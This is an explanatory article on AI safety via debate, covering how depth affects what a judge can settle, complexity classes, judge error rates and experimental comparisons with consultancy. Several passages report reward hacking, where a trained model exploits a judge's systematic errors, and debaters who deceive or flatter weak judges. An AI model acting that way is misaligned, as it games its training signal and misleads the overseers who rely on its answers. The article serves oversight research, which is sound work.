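# Recursive debate depth: how many rounds of argument a judge needs to reach the truth

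## What a debate is, and what it has to beat

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker or less informed judge decides who won. The judge in that paper is a person, but many later experiments use a smaller language model. How long the debate has to run is still an open question. In theory, each added statement lets the judge settle harder questions, but it also takes up the judge's time, and a real judge may learn nothing from it.

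### Why training needs a verdict

Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs and reinforcing those that score well. For some tasks a program can supply the score, for example by checking a mathematical answer against a reference. For others, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is good. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several reasons why people judge wrongly. They have biases. They lack knowledge, for example of the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. And some problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more computation than a person can do.

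A mistaken judge does more harm in training than in an ordinary conversation, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, study training in which an AI model supplies the scores. Over many training steps, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which is called "reward hacking". They used mathematics problems with known answers so that they could measure the damage, although a judge is only needed when such answers are unavailable.

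*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a task with no answer key, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Suppose the agent calculated statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then built its analysis around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss this. A second AI system of equal ability could look for it, and the expert would then need to check one accusation instead of the entire project.

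Debate is therefore mainly a way to produce a training signal. After training, the system can answer without an opponent, and Irving and colleagues expect that it normally would.

### The rules, and the claim behind them

The simplest game has two debaters, Alice and Bob. Both see the question and each states an answer. They then alternate short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads all of it and names a winner, under an instruction such as "choose whoever told you the most useful true thing". The payoff is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge model voted eight times on each debate and Alice's reward was her share of the votes: six out of eight gave her 0.75 and left Bob 0.25. (Strictly this is a constant sum of 1, which leaves the players' incentives the same.)

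Unlike in a school debate or a trial, each debater in this game chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments drop this rule and assign one side the wrong answer so that somebody argues for it. A debater can also win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, however many other arguments the opponent has made, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for points they leave unanswered. A debater who abandons one argument for another concedes the first.

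Irving and colleagues chose these conventions to keep debates short. The full justification of an answer is a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies to the counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both players are strong, each picks the most damaging reply available at every step, so the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. The one-flaw rule works poorly for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For those, the proposal is that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence.

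Debate depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar loses to an honest opponent of equal skill, and training AI systems to win debates also trains them to be honest. More exactly, the hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

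An informal game at OpenAI shows why one might believe that honest debaters have an advantage. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that is consistent with the first, and Alice only has to find one place where his story fails. The honest player usually won, but the play was casual, and Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment for later.

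The claim is empirical, and it can fail. If two debaters see how a coin lands and the judge doesn't, argument won't help, because the judge can't check either debater's account. A judge may also cling to a prior belief whatever the debaters say. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier because it helps careful judges settle harder questions but also trains debaters to flatter prejudiced judges.

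Some evidence from language models favours the claim. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, held a tournament between AI debaters and found that a given model persuaded the judge more often when it was defending the correct answer. This advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found an advantage for the correct side, over a wider range of tasks, but it did not clearly grow with persuasiveness. Having an opponent may matter a good deal. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single model argued its case to people, and truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to the listeners who most need help, those with little confidence in their own view.

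### Turns, rounds and depth

A turn is one statement by one debater. A round is one exchange in which each debater speaks once. The debaters speak either in sequence, so that the second can answer the first, or simultaneously, so that neither sees the other's statement beforehand. Depth is the number of turns the judge sees, counting the proposed answer as the first.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation:

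- **Depth 0.** The judge picks a destination unaided.
- **Depth 1.** Alice proposes Alaska. The judge can say whether Alaska sounds pleasant but has no idea whether somewhere better exists.
- **Depth 2.** Bob answers with Bali. This is a critique, the first statement that assesses or attacks the proposed answer. Bali is warmer, and the judge leans towards it.
- **Depth 3.** Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. This is a rebuttal, a later statement that responds to an opponent's argument. Alaska is ahead again.

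With a fourth turn, Bob can reply that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and Bali wins. The judge at depth 3 therefore picks the wrong destination, even though the judge at depth 2 picks the right one without considering passports. An extra turn can make the verdict worse, and a judge's feeling of certainty is a poor reason to stop. In the original game, the debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

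In this example, depth 2 would be enough if the judge could reliably rank any two destinations. Whenever Alice named anything but the best place, Bob would name a better one and win, so Alice would have to open with the best. The third and fourth turns are needed only because this judge is bad at comparing Alaska with Bali. A question is harder, in this sense, when the judge needs help to assess the critique, and perhaps more help to assess the rebuttal.

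Published work uses "round" and "turn" loosely. The "two round debate" in the 2018 paper has two turns, one from each side. Kenton and colleagues in 2024 cut debates from three "turns" to one, but each of those "turns" was a round containing two statements. A single simultaneous round is especially misleading, because the judge sees two turns and neither replies to the other. The 2026 training experiments of Kenton and colleagues match depths 1, 2 and 3 most closely. Their protocol A is a solution, AB adds a critique, and ABA adds a rebuttal. Li and colleagues point to something like depth 3 already in large-scale use, in mathematical training where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

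"Multi-agent debate" is a different method, which *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) presented as a way to improve answers. Several models read one another's answers and revise their own. In the version that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, they then take a majority vote, with no judge. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit from more rounds of such discussion, and *Debate or Vote* (2025) credited most of the gain to the vote, but neither finding applies to debates meant to inform a weaker judge.

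### What the judge could do without a debate

A debate is worth running only if it works better than a method that takes less effort. The usual comparison is with "direct question answering", a phrase that can refer to quite different methods.

The baseline that a debate has to beat can be the judge answering alone, at depth 0. Khan and colleagues asked two-option questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judging alone, models were right 48% of the time and people 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so the baseline also depends on what the judge can see.

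It can also mean that the judge rates one proposed answer, at depth 1. Much ordinary training works in roughly this way. It is also the baseline in the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, where the judge reads Alice's solution and votes on whether her final answer is correct. To beat this baseline, a debate has to expose errors the judge would have missed.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, another baseline for debate. One expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions, but nobody argues the other side. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of training on human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

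On the science fiction questions, model judges were right 54% of the time after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. Human judges were right 78% of the time after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy.

These victories over consultancy are easier to win than they look. Half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, so a judge who believed them all would be right half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also let the consultant choose its own answer. Because it chose correctly 88% of the time on questions about a text hidden from the judge, judges who heard it were more accurate than judges who heard a debate in which one side had made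 the same choice. The debate judges did much better when the model had chosen wrongly and somewhat worse when it had chosen correctly. That tradeoff may be good for training, which should avoid rewarding a model's confident mistakes.

Whether debate beats the judge alone depends on what the debaters can add. In the same 2024 experiments, debate beat the unaided judge when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen (though the weakest judge model got no benefit), but it did not beat a judge who had the text. When the judge could see the whole problem from the start, debate helped little or not at all, and a judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse with the debate than without it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* anticipated something like this in 2019, when it advised experimenters that direct questions are enough unless the debaters know more than the judge.

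In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and also hears each side attack the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two differences with a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments for both answers from speakers who never saw each other's. Any gain in judge accuracy from double consultancy to debate therefore comes from refutation. This comparison matters most for depth, because if the first reply doesn't help the judge, there is little reason to add a second.

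### Turns, words and checking

"A short debate" can mean one with few turns, one with few words, or one in which the judge checks very little. Khan and colleagues separated the number of turns from the number of words by capping every transcript at 900 words. A debate had six statements of up to 150 words, and a consultancy had three of up to 300. Without a cap, a debate with more turns also contains more text, and the amount of text alone can sway a judge. In early training runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw the critiques grow until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Better judgement also doesn't require more words. When Michael and colleagues staged debates between people, the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies, and judges were 84%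 accurate in debates and 74% accurate in consultancies.

How much the judge checks can vary separately from the number of turns and the length of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step, a rule known as cross-examination. This debate has two turns if each statement counts as one. For a computation of a million elementary steps, the transcript is very long, but the judge reads only about 23 bits of it, most of them to find the place Bob is pointing at. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call each bit read a query. Li and colleagues use the same word for a question put to human judgement, which may take much more effort than reading a bit.

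## The 2018 proposal: each added turn lets the judge settle harder questions

Irving and colleagues argue that the number of turns a debate needs depends on the kind of question. To make this precise, they replace the human judge with an algorithm and ask which problems it can settle with a given number of turns. The vacation debate shows much of the reasoning without mathematics.

### One path through a tree of arguments

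In the debate over Alaska and Bali, Alice and Bob argued about passports, but they could have argued about many other things. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Alice could complain instead that Bali is too hot. Bob would answer that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice would reply that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob would point out that it is January. Other lines of argument concern jet lag and the price of the flight. If a debate has four turns and the speaker has ten options at each, the judge hears only one of 10,000 possible debates.

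One line of argument can be enough for the judge because each debater chooses the argument most likely to win. At the fourth turn, Bob gives a reply that convinces the judge, if he has one. Alice foresees this at the third turn, so she looks for an objection that Bob can't answer. If she is a strong player and still loses, none of her other objections would have won either. Bob's unused replies don't matter because he needed only one that worked, and the judge has heard it.

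The verdict therefore depends on the loser's skill. If Alice overlooked an objection that would have ruled out Bali, the judge learns little from the debate about the rest of the tree.

The same reasoning explains why a debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice gives up on Alaska at the third turn and suggests Hawaii, Hawaii may be a good idea, but she still loses because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Training should reward her for opening with the best destination, and she would have less reason to do that if she could switch later. Commitment also makes lying harder. In the paper's small experiment with handwritten digits, liars did much better when they didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance.

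### Why the debate ends with a resignation

The judge changed sides with every turn of that debate and could have felt sure each time, because people can't tell when they are missing a decisive fact.

The debaters are in a better position to know. Bob is losing after the third turn but continues because he knows about expedited passport service. Alice is losing after the fourth turn, and she resigns only if she expects that nothing she could add would change the judge's mind. Because she wants to win, her resignation is evidence that she looked for a further argument and found none.

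A debate with a fixed number of turns can end before the judge's opinion settles. Irving and colleagues regard the method as failing if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. Experimenters can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

A debater can also argue that a question needs more turns than the debate allows. Suppose a 100-turn debate is about who wins a certain board game. Alice claims that the game will take more than 100 moves to settle. The two then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has shown that the question is too deep for this debate. The judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance only when the claim survives such a challenge, since otherwise a debater could claim ignorance about everything.

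### The ladder

Suppose the judge is an algorithm, H, that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Irving and colleagues use "step" and "round" here to mean one turn.

| Depth | Formula | In words | Problems the judge can settle |
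|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | The judge works out the answer alone. | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | There is an x that makes the judge say yes. | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | There is an x such that, for all y, the judge says yes. | Σ₂P, the second level |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | There is an x such that, for all y, there is a z that makes the judge say yes. | Σ₃P, the third level |
| n | n alternating choices | Alice and Bob take turns, n in all. | ΣₙP, the nth level |
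| Grows polynomially with q | Alternating choices | Longer questions get longer debates. | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is deciding whether there is a route through fifty cities shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be very hard, but if Alice writes one down, the judge only has to add up the distances.

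At depth 2, the judge can settle a claim about every alternative, such as "no destination is better than Alaska", without checking each one, because Bob searches for an exception. Depth 3 adds questions where the judge needs Alice's help to assess what Bob found.

The levels for every fixed n together make up the polynomial hierarchy. A debate moves up a level only when the speaker changes. If Alice makes two statements in a row, she reaches the same level as with one, because she could have combined them. A consultancy with a deterministic algorithmic judge therefore stays at NP however long it lasts, since nobody makes the "for all" choice.

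### Why many turns reach PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and counting the primes below some enormous number. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

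The proof is short because it uses a textbook result. Any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of the form "there is an x₀ such that for all x₁ there is an x₂ …", with polynomially many choices and a final condition that H can check. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for all" choices. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can always win if it is false.

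The rewriting is possible because debaters can cut a long computation in half over and over. Suppose a program has 20 bits of memory, which can be in about a million states. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that finishes takes at most about a million steps. Alice claims that the program ends with "yes". She states what the memory contained at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after 20 halvings they are arguing about one step, which the judge checks.

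If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true midpoint each time, and whichever half Bob picks will be correct. If it is false, at least one half will contain an error whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob can follow the error down to a single step. This takes 40 turns after the opening claim. Doubling the memory to 40 bits raises the maximum running time to about a trillion steps but adds only 40 turns. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for checking a long simulation, such as one of a physical process.

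Debate with this kind of judge can't settle questions outside PSPACE, either. A computer with polynomial memory can work through the entire tree of possible debates one path at a time, erasing each path before it starts the next, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

In theory, the judge doesn't need to follow the whole debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, much as an amateur can check that each move in a Go game is legal and count the score at the end. But Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would judge less well under these conditions.

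The halving procedure can fail when each step of a simulation includes random noise, because Alice can choose noise that is plausible at each step but adds up to an extremely improbable result. Fixing all the random numbers in advance prevents this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play that version. They leave finding a natural protocol for such cases as an open problem.

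### What the theorem takes for granted

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later describes the original model as having two debaters with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time judge. Real debaters will miss arguments. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will also be mostly honest, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

The higher levels depend on the judge trusting the players to play optimally. At depth 2 the judge sees only one y, and the "for all" holds only if Bob would have found a better y had one existed. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* includes this condition in its definition of what a method can reach, which requires the judge to be able to trust the answer if the model is optimal, but not to verify it. Without that condition, the judge can only check the transcript, and debate reaches only NP.

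One commenter on that post argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P in polynomial time, no trained system will play these debates optimally, so an argument that honesty wins under optimal play doesn't show that the trained system is safe. Another replied that knowing what happens under optimal play is still useful, just as it is useful to prove that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a developer work out how far from optimal a debater can be before the result fails.

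The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and can be chosen to suit each problem, but developers have to work with human or AI judges as they are.

Complexity classes are also a crude measure of difficulty. They describe how the hardest cases of a problem grow with its size, but a particular question may be easy. For example, a judge choosing a vacation who can afford only Alaska needs just one turn. The same commenter who defended the theory pointed out that people can solve small instances of very hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P.

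Finally, nobody has proved that the levels differ. Most complexity theorists believe they do, but even the claim that PSPACE contains problems outside P is a conjecture. If two neighbouring levels of the polynomial hierarchy were equal, all the fixed levels above would equal them too, and raising the fixed number of turns beyond that point would not, in principle, let the judge settle harder questions.

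### What to make of a claim that nobody challenges

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) asked the AI Alignment Forum what a human judge should do when Alice makes a claim and Bob does not challenge it. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 paper, answered with an inductive rule. When no time is left to argue, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. In a debate of length N + 1 in which nobody has challenged anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length N. Length here means the number of levels of challenge still available, not the number of turns already taken.

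Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of eight. Alice says the total is 92, with 50 in the first half of the list and 42 in the second. The judge can confirm that 50 and 42 make 92 but can't check either half. If Bob disputes the first half, Alice has to split it into two pairs and give the sum of each. If he disputes a pair, the judge adds the two numbers directly. Because Bob can expose a false claim about a pair this way, the judge can believe any such claim he leaves unchallenged. It is then reasonable to believe unchallenged claims about lists of four, and then of eight. Each time the list doubles in length, the debate needs one more level of challenge.

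Abramdemski objects that this works only once the debaters are good. Early in training, Bob may not know how to find an error, so his silence isn't evidence that Alice is right. An honest judge will then give little weight to Alice's claims about the two halves, so she gains nothing by making them and may never learn to split the problem.

Late in training the judge may trust the debaters too much. If Alice chooses her answer first and usually chooses well, the judge can just believe her, and catching her in a lie about a detail may not change the verdict. In a parody debate, the first AI announces a total, refuses to give reasons and accuses the second of lying. The second gives the sums of both halves, but this only exposes it to attack, and it loses. If the two sides were assigned in advance, the judge could no longer tell who is probably right from who chose first. abramdemski accepted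 that this answers much of the worry about late training.

Christiano granted that the assumption is false when training begins. Even later, he said, the judge knows only something weaker: neither debater expects to win by a significant margin if they make a challenge. But under his rule, a debater who gives reasons beats one who gives none, unless the opponent challenges those reasons. A dishonest justification may therefore win at first, but once opponents learn to challenge it, a debater will need a justification they can defend.

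This reply is most convincing when training can start from claims the judge can check. A debater who lies about the sum of two numbers loses at once, so opponents have a reason to learn that challenge first and can then build on it to learn harder ones. The reply is weaker for questions that offer no such starting point. For those, Christiano wanted the judge to remain uncertain. If Alice supports a claim with two others and no time remains to examine them, the judge should accept her argument only if every part is self-evident, and "I don't know but I suspect X" should beat "definitely X". He called the question of how much a judge can infer from a defensible claim "basically the open research question".

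### A judge who makes mistakes

The theorem assumes an error-free judge, but even a small error rate can matter a lot. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a question has 100 plausible wrong answers, and the judge, rating each one alone, has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a right answer. A dishonest debater who knows the judge well will look for a wrong answer the judge would accept. The chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

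Now suppose an honest opponent can critique each answer and has two good refutations of each wrong one. The judge wrongly dismisses any given refutation 1% of the time. A wrong answer wins only if the judge would dismiss both, which happens once in 10,000 cases. Over 100 wrong answers, the chance that any of them wins is about 1%.

The second turn lets Bob search for objections to Alice's answer. This helps when Bob is honest, but a dishonest Bob can search too. If Alice's answer is correct and Bob has 100 false objections, each with a 1% chance of fooling the judge, he has a 63% chance of finding one that works. A third turn lets Alice respond, and if she has two good rebuttals to every false objection, Bob's chance falls to about 1%. But if Alice is lying, the third turn gives her the last word, and whoever speaks last can look for the judge's mistakes without facing a reply.

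These figures assume that the judge's errors on the two refutations are independent. If a judge who would dismiss one refutation would always dismiss the other, the second adds nothing, and the chance that some wrong answer wins is 63% again. If one error in ten comes from a blind spot that affects both refutations, that chance is about 10% instead of 1%.

There are good reasons to expect overlap. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates random mistakes from systematic ones. A protocol can reduce random mistakes by sampling enough answers, but it can avoid systematic ones only by asking different questions. Debaters may also steer an argument towards the unusual questions that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence that people will judge a debate correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than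 You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, training pressure leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that systems with shared weights and data may make the same ones. Two debaters trained by self-play typically share their weights, so Bob may miss the very errors that Alice makes.

UK AISI proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of all possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited power, Alice then wins only if her argument would hold up no matter which small fraction of questions the judge got wrong. A commenter objected that the judgements about any one topic may be a tiny fraction of the whole, so Bob could overrule all of them and defeat a true claim.

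### Good judges and bad judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued that debate amplifies good and bad judgement alike. If so, it may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this only an intuition, and warned that the threshold might vary from question to question or that the range between failure and success might be very large.

The invented judge behaves this way if the debate continues. Suppose the liar answers first and has 100 false statements available at every turn, the honest debater has two good replies to each, and the judge's errors are still independent. If p is the chance that any one refutation fails, the liar wins with probability 1 − (1 − p²)¹⁰⁰. For each further exchange, this result becomes the new p in the formula. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer wins.

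| Judge's error rate | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 63% | about 1% | about 1% | about 1% |
| 2% | 87% | 4% | 14% | 87% |

The first critique helps all three judges a lot. After that, more argument makes the best judge almost infallible, makes no difference to the middle one and makes the worst much less accurate. The dividing line is an error rate near 1%, because the liar has 100 statements to choose from. It would be near 10% if each false statement had three good replies instead of two. A judge can also get below the line if the debate narrows to an easier question, because only the error rate on the final question matters. For example, the dispute over eight numbers ends with a sum of two.

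Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found something like a threshold in language models. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with consultancy by balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions. On programming problems, debate added 14.3 percentage points when the judge was the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and a correspondingly weaker pair of debaters, it made no measurable difference. The weaker judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. These results support a minimum level of ability below which debate is useless, but not the more worrying half of the amplifier idea, that debate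 makes weak judges worse.

Judges above that level still relied on the critic. The 35-billion-parameter judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the questions a critic gets wrong are harder. Elasky and colleagues also point out that the judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may have had the same blind spots.

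## Counting primes by halving: how depth grows with the problem

For some questions, we can calculate how many turns a debate needs, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example.

There are 18 primes below 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19, and the judge can add and test one number for primality but doesn't have time to test all 64 numbers. Alice has to say how many of her 19 primes are below 32 and how many are not. If her two counts don't add up to 19, the judge rejects them. If they do, at least one of them is false. Bob disputes a false count, and Alice has to split that count's range in the same way. Each range in the table includes its lower end but not its upper end.

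| Halving | Range | Alice's count | Alice's split | Half Bob disputes | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 32 to 64 | 7 |
| 2 | 32 to 64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 48 to 64 | 3 |
| 3 | 48 to 64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 48 to 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 48 to 56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 48 to 52 | 0 |
| 5 | 48 to 52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 50 to 52 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 to 52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 51 alone | 0 |

The judge now tests 51, which is 3 × 17, and Alice loses. Each halving takes two turns, one for Alice's split and one for Bob's choice, so six halvings take 12 turns, and the opening claim brings the depth to 13. In the 2018 version, Alice gives her first split together with the total, which saves a turn. If Alice had said 18, she could have given the true count for every range, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true claim about a single number.

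Bob had no real choice in this debate, because only one half was false each time. Alice could choose where to put her extra prime, and she chose 51, which many people would mistake for a prime.

### One more halving for each doubling

Each doubling of the range adds one halving, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n halvings to reach a single number, or 2n turns after the opening claim. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, takes 200 turns. The judge does 100 additions and one primality test.

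Halving saves time for the judge but not for the debaters, who have much more to do. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about a thousand trillion for this range. Alice also needs the correct count for whichever half Bob disputes.

The number of turns also depends on how many numbers the judge can handle unaided. A judge who can count the primes among eight numbers could have stopped the first debate at 48 to 56, after three halvings. But doubling the judge's capacity removes only one halving, so a somewhat better judge makes little difference when the range is enormous.

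Alice could also cut each range into more pieces. With eight pieces at a time, two cuts are enough to get from 64 numbers to one, and the debate takes four turns after the opening claim instead of 12, but the judge has to add eight counts at each cut. For the range of 2¹⁰⁰, cutting into 1,024 pieces reduces 100 halvings to ten cuts, each with 1,024 counts to add. Using more pieces means fewer turns but more reading for the judge, and with any fixed number of pieces the turns still increase as the range grows.

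### Simulations, with and without chance

Halving settles a dispute about a deterministic simulation just as it did for the program with 20 bits of memory. Suppose a robot moves one place left or right every second, and a fixed rule determines the direction from its current position. Six halvings reduce a dispute about 64 seconds to a single second, which the judge can check by applying the rule once.

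Suppose the robot instead tosses a fair coin each second, going right on heads and left on tails. After 64 seconds it will usually be within 16 places of where it started. Alice claims that it went right every time and ended up 64 places away. Whichever half Bob disputes in each round, the debate ends at a single second in which Alice says the robot went right. The judge has no reason to object, because the robot goes right half the time, even though the chance of 64 heads in a row is about one in 18 billion billion.

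Irving and colleagues consider several ways for Bob to respond. One is to look for a quantity that behaves implausibly over the whole run. This is easy in the robot example, because Bob can point out that heads and tails should roughly balance. But they doubt that such a quantity always exists. In a weather simulation, for example, Alice might choose a few small gusts of ordinary strength that together produce a hurricane, while the average wind looks normal.

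Bob can also present another run that is just as plausible but leads to a different decision. If Alice's simulation shows a hurricane and his shows a calm week, the judge learns that one run isn't enough to decide whether to evacuate a city. But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a typical run by presenting a freak one.

Fixing the coin tosses in advance would make halving work again, but the debaters would have to know what those particular tosses lead to. This is especially hard in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly. Later protocols, starting with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, were designed to handle random computations.

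### Averages need depth, but the best option may not

Statistics pose another difficulty besides chance. Suppose the debate is about the average income of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) households. No single household can show that Alice's average is wrong, because any one income is compatible with almost any average. She has to split the households in half and give an average for each half, and Bob has to dispute one. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 halvings they reach one household. Irving and colleagues conclude that even simple statistics require debates of at least logarithmic depth, meaning that the number of turns grows with the number of halvings. The debaters also have to compute an average for each subset and describe the subsets in a way the judge understands.

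This applies to a debate that has to establish the average itself. A judge who can draw a random sample of a few thousand households may get a good enough estimate without a debate, provided the debaters don't choose the sample and a few extreme incomes don't dominate the total.

Unlike counting primes, finding the best option doesn't require more depth as the problem grows, because one better option is enough to refute a wrong answer. A judge who can compare any two vacation destinations needs only depth 2, even with a million to choose from.

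The same choice takes more depth in iterated amplification, a method that Paul Christiano and others were developing at the same time. A person breaks a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines its answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions. A person who can compare only two destinations at a time could find the best of 64 by asking for the best of each half and then comparing those two. Each subquestion splits in the same way until only two destinations are left to compare, so 64 destinations take six levels and about a million take 20.

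Debate is shallower here because training rewards Bob for finding the one comparison that undermines Alice's answer. In ordinary amplification, the model that asks subquestions imitates a person, and a person who doesn't know about Bali won't think to ask whether it beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues note that the advantage disappears if developers train the questioner to expose the answerer's errors, since the questioner then does Bob's job. Debate also lacks this advantage for averages, where both methods have to work down through the halves.

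### When the debate is too short

If the rules had allowed only six turns after Alice's opening claim about the primes, the debate would have ended with the range from 48 to 56 still in dispute. A judge who can't count the primes among eight numbers would have had to guess. As in the board game that took more than 100 moves, a debater should be able to win here by showing that the question needs more turns.

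Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller game. Alice wants the final number to be high and Bob wants it to be low. Alice moves first:

- **If she goes left,** Bob chooses between 7 and 2.
- **If she goes right,** Bob can end the game at 4 or let Alice choose between 5 and 1.

The value of the game is the number reached by perfect play. Bob claims that it is at most 4, and the debate allows only two moves. If Alice goes left, he picks 2. If she goes right, he ends the game at 4, because she would choose 5 if he continued. Bob can prove his claim in two moves, so Alice would lose if she argued that the debate was too short. The path with a third move doesn't affect the value.

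If the 4 is a 10 instead, Alice goes right. Bob can then end the game at 10, which disproves his claim, or let her choose, which takes the debate past its limit. He lets her choose. Alice has then shown that two moves can't establish his claim, and she should win by saying so. With one more move she would choose 5, so the claim was false.

A debater who claims ignorance therefore has to show that good play leads to the long path. Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves. The fact that such games exist doesn't justify calling an ordinary Go position undecidable.

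It is hard to decide how much proof of ignorance a judge should demand. In the vacation debate, Alice could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob needs an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska cancels out. A lenient judge may always find one that does, for example by deciding that Alaska's glaciers make up for Bali's better beaches. "Nobody can know" would then win almost any debate about what to do, and training would produce systems that never answer. If the judge is too strict, debaters learn to sound certain when they shouldn't.

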